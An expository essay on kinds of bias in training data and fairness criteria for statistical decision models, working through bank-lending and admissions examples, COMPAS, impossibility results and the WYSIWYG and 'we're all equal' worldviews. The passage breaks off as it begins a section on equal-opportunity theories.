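# Types of bias in data and the theories of justice used to judge them

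## What bias in data means and where moral judgement enters

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a course of treatment or bail. These models learn patterns from records of past cases and apply them to new people. Some records describe certain groups inaccurately, while others accurately reflect how badly those groups were treated. Either way, the resulting decisions tend to repeat the problem. The usual explanation is "biased data", a phrase that covers several different faults. Over the past decade, computer scientists have sorted these faults into types, and some have worked with philosophers to try to match each type to a theory of justice that would explain what is wrong with it. Whether the matches hold depends partly on which meaning of "bias" is used.

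### From records to decisions

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a hypothetical loan-approval system. A team picks a population, such as everyone who has applied for a loan in one state, and draws a sample from it. For each person in the sample, the team records features, which are the inputs the model will use (income, occupation, debt history), and a label, which is the outcome it will learn to predict (whether the person repaid). With 1,000 people in the sample, the team might fit the model on 600, use 100 to choose between candidate versions and keep 300 for a final test. The finished model gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the bank lends to those who score above a threshold.

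In the notation of *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, X stands for the features and Y for the label, with Y = 1 for a borrower who repaid. The best possible score is then

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the share of people with features x whose label is 1. If the bank minds both kinds of mistake equally, it makes the fewest mistakes by lending whenever r(x) exceeds 1/2. If a bad loan costs it more than a missed good one, it should set the bar higher. Real learning algorithms approximate this score from a limited sample.

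Every term in that formula refers to the recorded data. A better algorithm fits those data more closely, which is an improvement only if the data are sound. If clerks entered Y wrongly for one group, even a flawless algorithm would reproduce their errors. Deleting the protected attribute, the characteristic (such as sex or ethnicity) that defines the groups being compared, doesn't help much either. *Classification* points out that visits to a particular website may correlate only slightly with being female, but a browsing history contains many such correlations, which together let a model infer sex quite well.

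### Bias relative to what?

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in an older, neutral sense to mean a deviation from a standard. There are several kinds of standard, so there are several kinds of bias, and the same model can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another.

Statistical bias is a departure from a statistical standard, such as the true value in a population. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car whose training data all come from Pittsburgh. The data may be statistically unbiased relative to driving in Pittsburgh but substantially biased relative to driving across the United States, where the makers intend to sell the car. Legal bias is a departure from a legal norm, as when a lender's model uses a variable that the law forbids lenders to use. Moral bias is a departure from a moral norm.

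People often treat statistical bias as a sign of moral bias, and sometimes they are right to. In the US figures that Danks and London cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are far from women's share of the general population. The engineering figure looks more suspicious because workplaces have a history of discriminating against women and no comparable history against men. But something objectionable could be keeping men out of speech pathology too. Settling either case requires a moral standard and facts beyond these percentages about how people enter the jobs.

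The standards can also conflict. Suppose sex helps predict loan repayment but the law forbids lenders to use it. Leaving sex out of a model avoids legal bias but makes the estimates less accurate, which is a statistical bias. Danks and London also describe developers of a healthcare allocation system who do not want it to preserve an unjust status quo. They might deliberately train it on data showing the distribution they think right, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one.

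Calling a system biased therefore conveys very little unless the speaker names the standard, and many definitions of bias don't name one. *Algorithmic Bias*, an encyclopedia entry by Birhane (2026), counts performance that is "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate", which groups moral wrongs with plain errors. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions do have a standard, the decision-maker's profit. On such a definition, a bank is biased if it turns away women who would have repaid, because it loses money, but not if it turns away women whom past injustice has made poor, so long as refusing them is profitable. If Kasy is right, some measures that look purely statistical already depend on a judgement about whose interests count.

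### Seven places where bias gets in

Suresh and Guttag sort biases by the stage of a model's life cycle at which they arise, and they motivate this with two similar cases. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. The model had too little data on women who had heart attacks, so she adds more of their records and retrains it, and its performance on women improves. A colleague has a model that predicts how suitable job candidates are, and it underrates women. He also collects more data on women, but the model doesn't improve, because its labels are flawed ratings by human assessors and the new records have the same kind of ratings.

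Their list has seven entries. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022), which applies the list to systems that identify people by voice, places three of them in the "data generation" stream and four in model building and use. The three data biases are these:

- **Historical bias** arises even when sampling and measurement are perfect, because the world itself is or was such that a faithful model does harm. An earlier version of the paper, Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), gives the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. A search engine that showed 5% women would be accurate, and one could still object to it.
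- **Representation bias** arises when the sample contains too little of some part of the population that the system will serve. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers that learned from it did worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India.
- **Measurement bias** arises when the features or labels are poor stand-ins for what the designers care about, especially when they are worse for one group than another. If a firm counts recorded errors to judge its factory workers, and inspects one site more often, the workers there will appear to make more mistakes.

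Of the remaining four, aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups for whom the same inputs mean different things. Learning bias comes from modelling choices, such as the objective the algorithm optimises, that widen gaps in performance. Evaluation bias comes from testing on benchmark data that do not resemble the eventual users, or from summary scores that hide poor results for a subgroup. Deployment bias comes from using a model for something other than its intended purpose. Attempts to link biases to moral views have focused on the data stage.

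Each type of data bias has to be remedied at a different point. Historical bias lies in how real traits and outcomes are distributed across people, measurement bias in how those traits are turned into recorded figures, and representation bias in the choice of whom to record. Collecting more data of the same sort changes only who is recorded. Suresh and Guttag do allow that a team could counter historical bias by deliberately sampling unevenly, so that the data no longer mirrors the world. The deliberately skewed healthcare data takes the same approach, which makes sense only to someone who has already decided that the world ought to look different.

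This is the most obvious point at which moral judgement enters. The earlier version of Suresh and Guttag's paper calls historical bias "a normative concern with the state of the world", and it is hard to see how else one could define it: by stipulation the data match the facts, so any deviation must be from a moral standard. Measurement and representation bias look like ordinary mistakes by comparison, which anyone could recognise whatever their politics. I̶n̶ ̶p̶r̶a̶c̶t̶i̶c̶e̶

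Creditworthiness cannot be observed directly, so someone has to decide what it consists of before anyone can say that a credit score mismeasures it. Likewise, a sample is unrepresentative only of a population that somebody chose. Even a clear error need not be an injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* treats as unsettled whether inaccurate data are also unfair, and suggests that the answer may depend on why the error occurred and how much harm it does.

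### One gap, several explanations

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) imagines a bank whose records show men repaying loans more often than women. He drew on real German credit data with a disparity of 11% between the sexes. In the version used here, which has invented numbers, 80 of 100 men and 70 of 100 women repaid on time. At least three explanations fit these figures.

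Perhaps the clerks were lenient with men and overlooked ten men's late payments, so the file shows 80 men repaying on time when only 70 did. In that case, men and women repaid on time equally often, and the whole gap between them in the file is measurement bias.

Perhaps the clerks were careful and the sample is good, but more of the women are single parents living on one income. Their expenses are harder to predict, and they really did fall behind more often. If unjust social conditions explain this, the gap is historical bias.

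Or perhaps each entry is correct, but the women on file don't represent the bank's female customers. Suppose a fifth of customers of each sex use the bank's poorer branches, and customers of either sex repay on time 60% of the time at those branches and 85% of the time elsewhere. The 100 men on file match that mix. Of the 20 from poorer branches, 12 repaid, and of the 80 from other branches, 68 repaid, for a total of 80. But 60 of the 100 women on file came from poorer branches. Of those 60, 36 repaid, and of the other 40, 34 repaid, for a total of 70. A file that reflected the bank's actual customers would show 80 for both sexes, so the gap is representation bias.

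The branches are an addition to Binns's case. He mentions the lenient clerks and the single parents together, as unjust structures that should not count against future women applicants. One reason to separate them is that correcting the clerks' entries makes the file more accurate, whereas adjusting for single parenthood makes it less accurate as a record of who paid on time. The bank therefore needs some justification other than accuracy for the second change. Binns also considers the possibility, which he calls perhaps implausible, that the gap comes from choices for which the borrowers are responsible. In that case his bank would see nothing to correct, though the file would still show 80 and 70.

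### Three ways to compare groups

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests of fairness, most of which are variants of three. Suppose the bank trains a model on its file and checks the model's predictions against the known outcomes of the same 200 borrowers.

| | Approved, repaid on time | Approved, paid late | Refused, repaid on time | Refused, paid late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
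| 100 women | 54 | 6 | 16 | 24 |

Write A for the borrower's sex, Y for the recorded outcome (1 for on time) and Ŷ for the model's decision (1 for approval).

**Demographic parity** holds when both groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman).

The model approves 80% of men and 60% of women, so it fails the criterion. The criterion's best-known weakness is that it ignores the outcome Y. A bank could satisfy it by approving equal proportions of men and women, even if it chose the men carefully and the women at random. A larger share of the approved women than of the approved men would then pay late, and women would acquire a bad record because of the bank's carelessness.

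**Separation** holds when people with the same outcome have the same chance of approval, whichever group they belong to:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = woman), for y = 0 and y = 1.

With y = 1, this compares true positive rates, the share of punctual payers whom the model approves: 72 of 80 men (90%) and 54 of 70 women (77%). With y = 0, it compares false positive rates, the share of late payers whom the model approves: 8 of 20 men (40%) and 6 of 30 women (20%). Separation fails in both cases, each time in men's favour. Its defenders care about whom the model's mistakes harm, and here the model is more than twice as likely to refuse a woman who would pay on time as a man who would.

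**Sufficiency** holds when people who receive the same prediction turn out the same way equally often in every group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = man) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = woman), for ŷ = 0 and ŷ = 1.

Among approved borrowers, 72 of 80 men and 54 of 60 women repaid on time (90% each). Among refused borrowers, 8 of 20 men and 16 of 40 women did (40% each), so sufficiency holds exactly. Sufficiency is close to calibration, which requires, for example, that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 repay. According to *Classification*, ordinary training often produces sufficiency without special effort, provided the model can detect group membership from its inputs. A bank that did nothing about fairness could easily end up with a table like this one.

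Separation and sufficiency both rely on the recorded outcome, so errors in the record can make either test give the wrong result. In the example of the lenient clerks, suppose that all ten men with a wrong entry are among the 80 whom the model approved. The model then satisfies sufficiency according to the record but not in reality, because only 62 of those 80 men (78%) actually paid on time, compared with 90% of the approved women.

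### COMPAS and the impossibility result

The conflict between these criteria became famous through COMPAS, a score that many US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica accused it of bias against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the figures for 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida. A "positive" here is a prediction of higher risk, so a false positive hurts the defendant, whereas in the lending table it helps the borrower. Among people who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Both error rates differ widely between the two groups, so COMPAS does not satisfy separation.

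Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied with a different test, which showed that similar shares of Black and white defendants with higher-risk scores went on to reoffend (63% and 59% in ProPublica's own table). In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores and colleagues argued that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias, and they found the score well calibrated. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a mistake in processing ProPublica's data had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it alters the predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the core of ProPublica's finding stands, and ProPublica and Northpointe had each correctly reported a different property of the same score.

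Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two properties come apart. Let p be a group's base rate, the share with the outcome in question, and let PPV be the share of positive predictions that prove correct. Then for any yes-or-no prediction

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose the bank raises its approval rate for punctual women to the men's 90% and keeps the share of approved women who repay on time (the PPV) at 90%. It then approves 63 punctual women and 7 of the 30 late-paying women, a false positive rate of 23%. The men's rate is still 8 out of 20, or 40%. In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance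 in error rates was unavoidable wherever the score had equal PPV.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about three conditions for scores. Scores must be calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome must receive the same average score in every group, and so must people who do not have it. All three conditions can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. They can hold approximately only if one of those special cases approximately holds. The result applies to human judges as well as software because the proof does not depend on how the scores are produced.

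Demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, has the same problem. A bank that predicted every repayment correctly would approve 80 men and 70 women. And if 90% of approved borrowers and 40% of refused borrowers would repay in both groups, equal approval rates would mean that men and women had the same overall repayment rate, which they do not in this file.

How much this matters for fairness is disputed. Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think that calling an incompatibility of statistics an impossibility of fairness mistakes "the map for the territory". Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* traces the main difficulties to treating each criterion as a necessary or sufficient condition of fairness. The alternative, as its title indicates, is to treat the criteria as evidence. Both positions are compatible with the theorems, and all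 three writers seem right that a failed test does not by itself prove an injustice.

The theorems also take the base rates as given, but much of the moral disagreement is about those rates. The COMPAS figures count arrests. Suresh and Guttag point out that police patrol minority communities more heavily, so an arrest is a skewed stand-in for a crime, like the clerks' entries. Some of the gap between groups might also reflect real differences that grew out of poverty and past discrimination, like the single parents' missed payments. The scores and arrest records alone are not enough to separate these two causes.

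Better facts would help to judge whether the file is biased, but they would not settle the question. Suppose an investigator cleared the clerks, checked the sample and traced the bank's ten-point gap entirely to single parenthood. A luck egalitarian, who objects to disadvantages for which people are not responsible, would ask how far the women were responsible for their situation. A follower of John Rawls would ask whether equally talented and motivated people had had equal prospects. Someone who takes data at face value ("what you see is what you get") would see no distortion, while someone who assumes that groups do not differ in the traits that matter ("we're all equal") would presume that the data were distorted. They could all accept the investigator's report and still disagree about whether the file is biased, because their moral assumptions differ.

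## Two worldviews about what data reveal

The names "what you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG) and "we're all equal" (WAE) come from *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016). The three computer scientists noticed that published definitions of fairness each made sense alone but conflicted with one another, and they traced the conflicts to unstated beliefs about how records relate to the people they describe. They turned two of those beliefs into axioms and proved which kind of decision rule works under each.

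### Three spaces

Suppose a college wants students with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal. Applicants' actual grit belongs to what Friedler and colleagues call the construct space, which contains people's true traits relevant to the decision. Nobody can measure grit directly, so the college uses a questionnaire, and the answers belong to the observed space. Offers and rejections make up the decision space. Friedler and colleagues also give the examples of IQ as a proxy for intelligence and years of experience as a proxy for knowledge of a job.

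Each space has a distance, a number for how different two people or two decisions are. A rule f that assigns decisions to people is fair, on their definition, if

d_P(x, y) ≤ ε implies d_O(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ε′,

where d_P is the distance between two applicants' true traits and d_O is the distance between the decisions they get. In words, applicants who are really alike (to within ε) must get decisions that are alike (to within ε′). The definition places no condition on applicants who are unlike. It is a version of individual fairness, an idea that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012.

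The college can't check whether it meets this definition, because it sees questionnaire answers rather than true traits. It has to make an assumption about the construct space that it can't test with its data alone.

### The two axioms

WYSIWYG is an assumption about recording. The distortion of a mapping f from one space to another is the smallest number ρ such that, for every pair of people p and q,

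|d_X(p, q) − d_Y(f(p), f(q))| ≤ ρ.

If two applicants differ by 10 points in ability and by 13 points on a test, the test has a distortion of at least 3. WYSIWYG holds if the distortion between the construct space and the observed space is at most a very small ε, such as 0.01.

Distortion depends only on the distances between people, so a test that gave everyone five extra points would have none. But it is set by the pair whose distance changes most, so one able applicant who sat the test with a fever could violate the axiom. Friedler and colleagues don't mean it that strictly, since they think someone who accepts WYSIWYG can deal with random noise by standard statistical methods. The axiom is also too weak for their proofs, because it requires only that some low-distortion mapping exist, not that the actual recording process have low distortion. Their revised version, *The (Im)possibility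 of Fairness* (2021), avoids this problem by requiring the recording process to preserve people's relative positions.

WAE is an assumption about groups and concerns the construct space alone. For every pair of groups X_i and X_j,

W(X_i, X_j) < ε,

where W is the Wasserstein distance and ε is again small. To find W, imagine moving the members of one group along the ability scale until their distribution matches the other group's. W is the smallest average distance they would have to travel. If two groups' abilities have distributions of the same shape but averages 10 points apart, W is 10. WAE allows individuals to differ as much as they like, provided each group has about the same mix.

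To measure how unevenly a mapping treats groups, Friedler and colleagues use group skew:

σ = ρ_b / ρ_w.

Skew is the change in the distances between groups divided by ρ_w, the average change in the distances within them. They call skew between true traits and records structural bias, which is another name for measurement bias. Skew between records and decisions is direct discrimination. The whole process, from true traits to decisions, is non-discriminatory if its skew is at or below a chosen limit. Dividing by ρ_w is awkward because a process that also distorted the distances within each group would have a lower skew.

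### An admissions test with averages of 70 and 60

Suppose 400 city applicants and 400 rural applicants take a college's entrance test. The city scores are spread evenly from 50 to 90, with 10 applicants per point, and average 70. The rural scores are spread evenly from 40 to 80 and average 60. The college has 200 places and wants the most able applicants.

An admissions officer who accepts WYSIWYG treats each score as a measure of that applicant's ability. She concludes that city applicants' 10-point higher average reflects a real difference in ability, and she sets one cut-off for everyone. A cut-off of 75 fills the places with 150 city applicants and 50 rural ones.

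An officer who accepts WAE believes that ability has the same distribution in both groups, so the test must have created the gap. If the test ranks people correctly within each group, a rural applicant with 72 is as able as a city applicant with 82. This officer sets cut-offs of 80 for city applicants and 70 for rural ones, and admits 100 from each group. Compared with the WYSIWYG policy, 50 city applicants who scored between 75 and 80 lose their places to 50 rural applicants who scored between 70 and 75.

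WAE does not support the assumption that the test ranks applicants correctly within each group. An average shortfall of 10 points could also arise if the test understated the ability of half the rural applicants by 20 points and measured the other half correctly. The 100 highest-scoring rural applicants would then not be the 100 most able.

The gap might also be partly real. In the last row of the table, test scores are accurate for city applicants and 5 points too low for every rural applicant. The cut-offs in each row would admit the 200 ablest people if that row were true.

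| If this is true | Average ability (city, rural) | Correct cut-offs (city, rural) | Places (city, rural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scores are accurate | 70, 60 | 75, 75 | 150, 50 |
| The groups are equal | 70, 70 | 80, 70 | 100, 100 |
| Half the gap is real | 70, 65 | 77.5, 72.5 | 125, 75 |

### What the theorems guarantee

Friedler and colleagues first prove that under WYSIWYG, a decision-maker who treats similar records similarly also treats similar people similarly. The proof adds up the distortions. Suppose two applicants' abilities differ by at most 2 points, the test distorts that gap by at most 1 point, and the college's rating distorts it by at most 1 more. Their ratings then differ by at most 4 points.

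That guarantee holds for finely graded ratings, but their next theorem shows that it fails when the college must either admit or reject each applicant. Unless the college admits everyone or no one, it needs a cut-off. If the cut-off is 75, an applicant with 75.1 gets in and one with 74.9 does not, though their abilities are almost the same. (The proof assumes that applicants fill the scale without large gaps. If nobody had scored between 65 and 85, a cut-off of 75 would not separate applicants with similar scores.) So when they introduce these results by saying that under WYSIWYG "we can always be fair", the claim is too strong for most real admissions.

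A lottery would avoid the problem, because Dwork and colleagues' definition of individual fairness applies to the chances of each outcome, not to the outcome itself. If the chance of admission rose steadily from zero at 65 to 100% at 85, the applicants with 74.9 and 75.1 would have chances of 49.5% and 50.5%. The drawback is that the college would turn away some applicants who were more able than others it admitted.

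Friedler and colleagues' theorem about WAE concerns group outcomes. If the groups lie within ε of each other in true ability, and the college's decisions put them within ε′ of each other, then the skew of the whole process is at most max(ε, ε′)/δ. The groups start and end close together, so the distance between them cannot have changed much. Here δ is the size of a small random shift that they add to every point so that the denominator of the skew is never zero. The bound is useful only if ε and ε′ are small compared with δ. It holds however badly the test measured people, because it doesn't depend on the recording process.

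This depends on the groups being equal. Suppose half the gap is real, as in the table's last row, so the 200 ablest applicants are 125 city and 75 rural. A college that equalises outcomes admits 100 from each group, so 25 city applicants lose places to less able rural ones. Friedler and colleagues give a similar counterexample and count the result as discrimination against the abler group. They also show that using the raw scores discriminates against the other group. In this example, it would give city applicants 25 places too many.

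They nevertheless conclude that anyone who believes in structural bias should use group fairness mechanisms, because only those avoid discrimination. Their counterexample doesn't support this, because it contains structural bias and the group mechanism still fails. The conclusion follows only if WAE is also true.

Binns questions the link between worldviews and kinds of fairness from another angle. He imagines a college that decides adversity has lowered one group's scores on the SAT, the American admissions test, by an average of 100 points. The college could then count an applicant from that group with 1500 as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1600. It would be applying individual fairness, which treats similar applicants similarly, while rejecting the raw scores. In the city and rural example, an officer who treated a rural 72 as similar to a city 82 would admit the same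 200 people as one who set out to equalise the groups. A college's worldview determines which records it counts as similar, and it can put that judgement into practice through either kind of mechanism.

### Both, either or neither

WYSIWYG and WAE can both be true, although people often present them as opposites. WYSIWYG describes how records relate to people, and WAE describes how groups compare. If city and rural applicants both averaged 65 on an accurate test, an officer could accept both axioms and would have nothing to correct.

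If the data show a gap between the groups' scores, at most one of the two worldviews can be true. If the scores match people's abilities and the groups have equal abilities, the groups must have equal scores. Dunkelau and Duong (2022) say in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* that the two worldviews contradict each other only because the data under consideration contain a gap.

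Both worldviews can also be false, as when only half the gap in the data is real, so evidence against one is not evidence for the other. Dunkelau and Duong make this mistake when they infer that an unreliable label points to WAE. If the bank's lenient clerks had overlooked five men's late payments instead of ten, the file would still have been wrong, but 75 men and 70 women would really have repaid on time.

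The group with the worse record may even be better qualified, which contradicts both axioms. Binns calls this view "What You See is the Opposite of What You Get". If rural applicants averaged 60 on a test that understated their ability by 15 points, their average ability would be 75, and equal admission would still give them too few places.

Whether WYSIWYG holds also depends on what one puts in the construct space. Dunkelau and Duong argue that WYSIWYG suits systems that predict students' performance, even though they accept that grading is biased. Such a system might use earlier grades to predict whether a student's final average will qualify her for a master's programme. The average is calculated from recorded grades, so the recorded grades are the relevant facts for this prediction, even if they are biased. If the university wanted to know how much students had learned, the same grades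 would be a distorted measure.

### Equal, or treated as equal

The "we're all equal" (WAE) axiom can be read as a factual claim that the groups have the same distribution of the relevant trait. It can also be read as saying that the decision-maker should act as if they did, even if the groups may differ, because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both readings because the mathematical outcome is the same, and they call the motivation for choosing an axiom "ultimately mathematically irrelevant".

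Friedler and colleagues are right that both readings can lead to the same rule. An officer who thinks the test is wrong and an officer who thinks the schools were unfair may both set cut-offs of 80 and 70. But the theorem does not automatically cover the as-if reading. Suppose rural applicants really are 10 points behind at 18 because their schools were worse. If the construct space contains ability at 18, the groups are not equal in it, and by their own definition equal admission discriminates against city applicants. For the theorem to apply, the college has to put something else in the construct space, such as the ability applicants would have had if their schools had been equally good. The mathematics is the same after that substitution, but the reason for making it has to come from a moral view about what college places are for.

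Friedler and colleagues recognise that colleges face this choice. They describe one college that wants achievement at the time of admission, another that wants innate potential (which later authors treat as a separate space), and a third that wants to act as a social equaliser. Drawing on the economist John Roemer, they suggest that the answer depends on when in life the playing field should be levelled. That is hard to reconcile with treating the motivation as irrelevant, because the motivation determines what the axiom is about.

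Different evidence also counts against each reading. A study showing that the test was accurate would refute the factual reading but not the as-if reading. To dispute the as-if reading, someone would have to argue that the gap came from applicants' own choices, or that colleges should not compensate for bad schools.

Research on the SAT contains both sorts of evidence. Friedler and colleagues cite a finding that some verbal questions work differently for African American test-takers, which suggests that scores may misstate ability. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) cites the 2015 averages for the maths section, 534 for white test-takers and 428 for Black test-takers, and notes that people often attribute the disparity to racial and class inequalities early in life. Such inequalities could easily produce a real difference in mathematical skill, in which case they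 support only the as-if reading. Yet the paper explains WAE as the assumption that "biased school systems and IQ tests" cause all the differences between groups. Biased school systems could include both unfair grading, which makes the record inaccurate, and poor teaching, which affects what pupils can actually do.

Binns blurs the distinction in a different way, by equating WYSIWYG with the view that gaps come from personal choices and WAE with the view that they come from unjust structures. His bank example shows why this doesn't work, because the record of the single parents' late payments is accurate but the cause may still be unjust.

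The difference matters after admission too. If the groups are equal, a rural student admitted with 72 should do as well as a city student admitted with 82. If the gap is real but undeserved, she will probably start behind. Suppose the college then uses the same test to decide who gets extra tuition. An officer who adopted the as-if reading for admissions and raised rural scores by 10 points would deny help to students who needed it if he used the raised scores again. Dunkelau and Duong make a related point about early-warning systems, where students benefit from an accurate prediction rather than a flattering one. An officer who holds the as-if reading should therefore adjust the scores only for admissions, while one who believes the factual reading could consistently adjust them for both purposes.

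### Disparity amplification

Yeom and Tschantz (2018) found group skew hard to compute and reason about, and proposed a simpler measure in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*. In the bank example, A is sex, Y is the recorded outcome and Ŷ is the decision. Y′ is the true outcome, which the clerks may have recorded incorrectly. The exact version of WAE is that Y′ is statistically independent of A, meaning that men and women actually repay on time equally often. The exact version of WYSIWYG is that Y′ = Y.

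A model shows disparity amplification if the gap in its decisions is larger than the gap in the true outcomes. For yes-or-no decisions, that means

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman)| > |P(Y′ = 1 | A = man) − P(Y′ = 1 | A = woman)|.

Yeom and Tschantz say that a worldview motivates a fairness test if the test meets two conditions whenever the worldview is true. Every model that passes the test must avoid amplification, and every perfectly accurate model must pass.

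WAE motivates demographic parity in this sense. Equal approval rates leave no gap to amplify, and if men and women really repay equally often, a perfect model approves them equally often. If WAE is false, a model that satisfies parity can't be perfectly accurate. Its accuracy for men and its accuracy for women can average at most 1 − ½ × (the true gap in repayment rates). Suppose 80% of men and 70% of women really repay on time. Under parity, even a bank that could foresee every payment would average at most 95% accuracy, for example by approving 80 of every 100 men and 80 of every 100 women, including 10 women who will pay late.

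WYSIWYG motivates separation. When a model satisfies separation, the gap in approvals equals the recorded gap in outcomes multiplied by the difference between the model's true and false positive rates, so it can't exceed the recorded gap. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 40%, the bank would approve 80 men and 75 women, a gap of 5 points against a recorded gap of 10. But if lenient clerks created the recorded gap, the true gap is zero and the 5-point gap in approvals is amplification. The 2021 version of Friedler and colleagues' paper likewise classes criteria based on error rates with WYSIWYG, because they depend on the recorded outcomes being correct.

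Sufficiency performs worst. The bank's original model met it exactly, yet the 20-point gap in approvals was double the recorded 10-point gap in repayment. Approved borrowers were 50 percentage points more likely to repay than refused ones (90% against 40%), so under sufficiency a 10-point gap in repayment requires a 20-point gap in approvals. The less well a model distinguishes good risks from bad, the larger the approval gap must be relative to the repayment gap. Yeom and Tschantz prove that a model can satisfy sufficiency with a gap in its decisions arbitrarily close to the maximum, and they take this as a reason to prefer separation.

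That argument is only as strong as the case against amplification. A defender of sufficiency could reply that a 20-point gap results when a bank with limited information applies the same risk standard to everyone. Yeom and Tschantz treat amplification as a reason to investigate a model, and they give a case that checking for amplification would miss. If half of the men and half of the women would repay, a model that was right about every man and wrong about every woman would approve half of each group and show no gap.

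Their basic definition also ignores which group the gap favours. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 70 of 100 women would repay, and the bank approves 70 of those men, all 70 of those women and 10 women who won't repay. The gap in approvals is 10 points, the same size as the true gap but in women's favour, so the model passes. A stronger definition later in the paper rejects this model because it permits a smaller gap when decisions depend less on the true outcome. Here the bank approves 93% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, a difference of about 73 percentage points, so the permitted gap is only 73% of the true one, or 7.3 points.

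### Between the extremes

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either worldview is often true, and they propose a range of positions between the two. Under their α-Hybrid worldview, the true gap is a fraction α of the recorded gap. WAE corresponds to α = 0. WYSIWYG implies α = 1, but α = 1 does not imply WYSIWYG, because the size of the gap could be recorded correctly even if individual records were wrong. The test for this worldview requires the gap in decisions to be no larger than α times the recorded gap. A bank that believed half its recorded 10-point gap was real could allow at most 5 points between men's and women's approval rates.

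Setting α too low reduces accuracy, and setting it too high allows amplification. Yeom and Tschantz would leave the value to "social research and public dialogue". α covers a narrower range than it appears to, because it cannot exceed 1 and the test ignores direction. If rural applicants scored 10 points lower than urban applicants but were actually 5 points more able, α would be ½, and a college could pass the test while favouring urban applicants.

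*A Continuous Framework for Fairness* (Hacker and Wiedemann, 2017) adjusts the scores themselves. Its parameter θ runs the opposite way, from 0 for WYSIWYG to 1 for WAE. At θ = 1, every group's scores are moved onto one common distribution, keeping the order of people within each group. In the admissions example, each city score falls by 5 and each rural score rises by 5, so both groups' scores range from 45 to 85. At θ = ½, the scores move half as far, and the 200 places go to 125 city and 75 rural applicants, which is correct if half the gap is real. A θ of about 0.78 would give roughly 111 and 89 places, just satisfying the "80 percent rule", an American legal guideline under which a disadvantaged group's success rate should be at least four-fifths of the advantaged group's.

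The common distribution is a barycentre, the one that requires the smallest overall change, measured by squared distance and weighted by group size. Dwork and colleagues had instead moved the disadvantaged group onto the privileged group's distribution. If the number of places is fixed, both methods admit the same people. But if the college admitted everyone with an adjusted score above 75, it would take 100 people from each group under the barycentre and 150 from each under the city distribution.

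*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) uses similar mathematics to move between three conflicting fairness criteria from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's theorem. It assumes that the recorded labels reflect reality, so a user who chooses a compromise between the criteria is still working within the WYSIWYG worldview about outcomes.

Hacker and Wiedemann describe θ as a choice of worldview, but also as "a deeply normative one". They think even factually correct scores may need adjusting if the trait is unevenly distributed across groups. One college might therefore set θ at ½ because it believes half the gap in scores is false, and another because it accepts the whole gap as real but wants to offset half of it. Both colleges would admit the same people until someone showed that the test was accurate. The first would then have to return θ to 0, while the second would have no reason to change.

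## How theories of equal opportunity sort group differences

A college that accepts a gap in test scores as real but wants to offset half of it needs a reason to treat that half differently. Theories of equal opportunity offer such reasons. They all allow some people to get better jobs, larger loans or places at better universities than others, but they disagree about which causes of those differences are acceptable.

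Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, surveyed what political philosophy could offer computer scientists, who had until then cited such theories only in passing. He concluded that "fairness" in their field is a placeholder for several egalitarian ideas, and that philosophy raises questions the metrics leave open. One is what to equalise. Egalitarians have proposed welfare, the capability to do certain things, and resources such as income. Another is whether the same standard suits every part of life. For example, it can be fair to require a test for a job but not for voting, even if everyone has an equal chance to sit it. Binns suggests that equal opportunity may suit job interviews and insurance, while airport security checks may call for equal outcomes, even where base rates differ. Equal opportunity seems to suit lending too.

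### Libertarian, formal and substantive opportunity

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three conceptions of equal opportunity, following the philosopher Richard Arneson.

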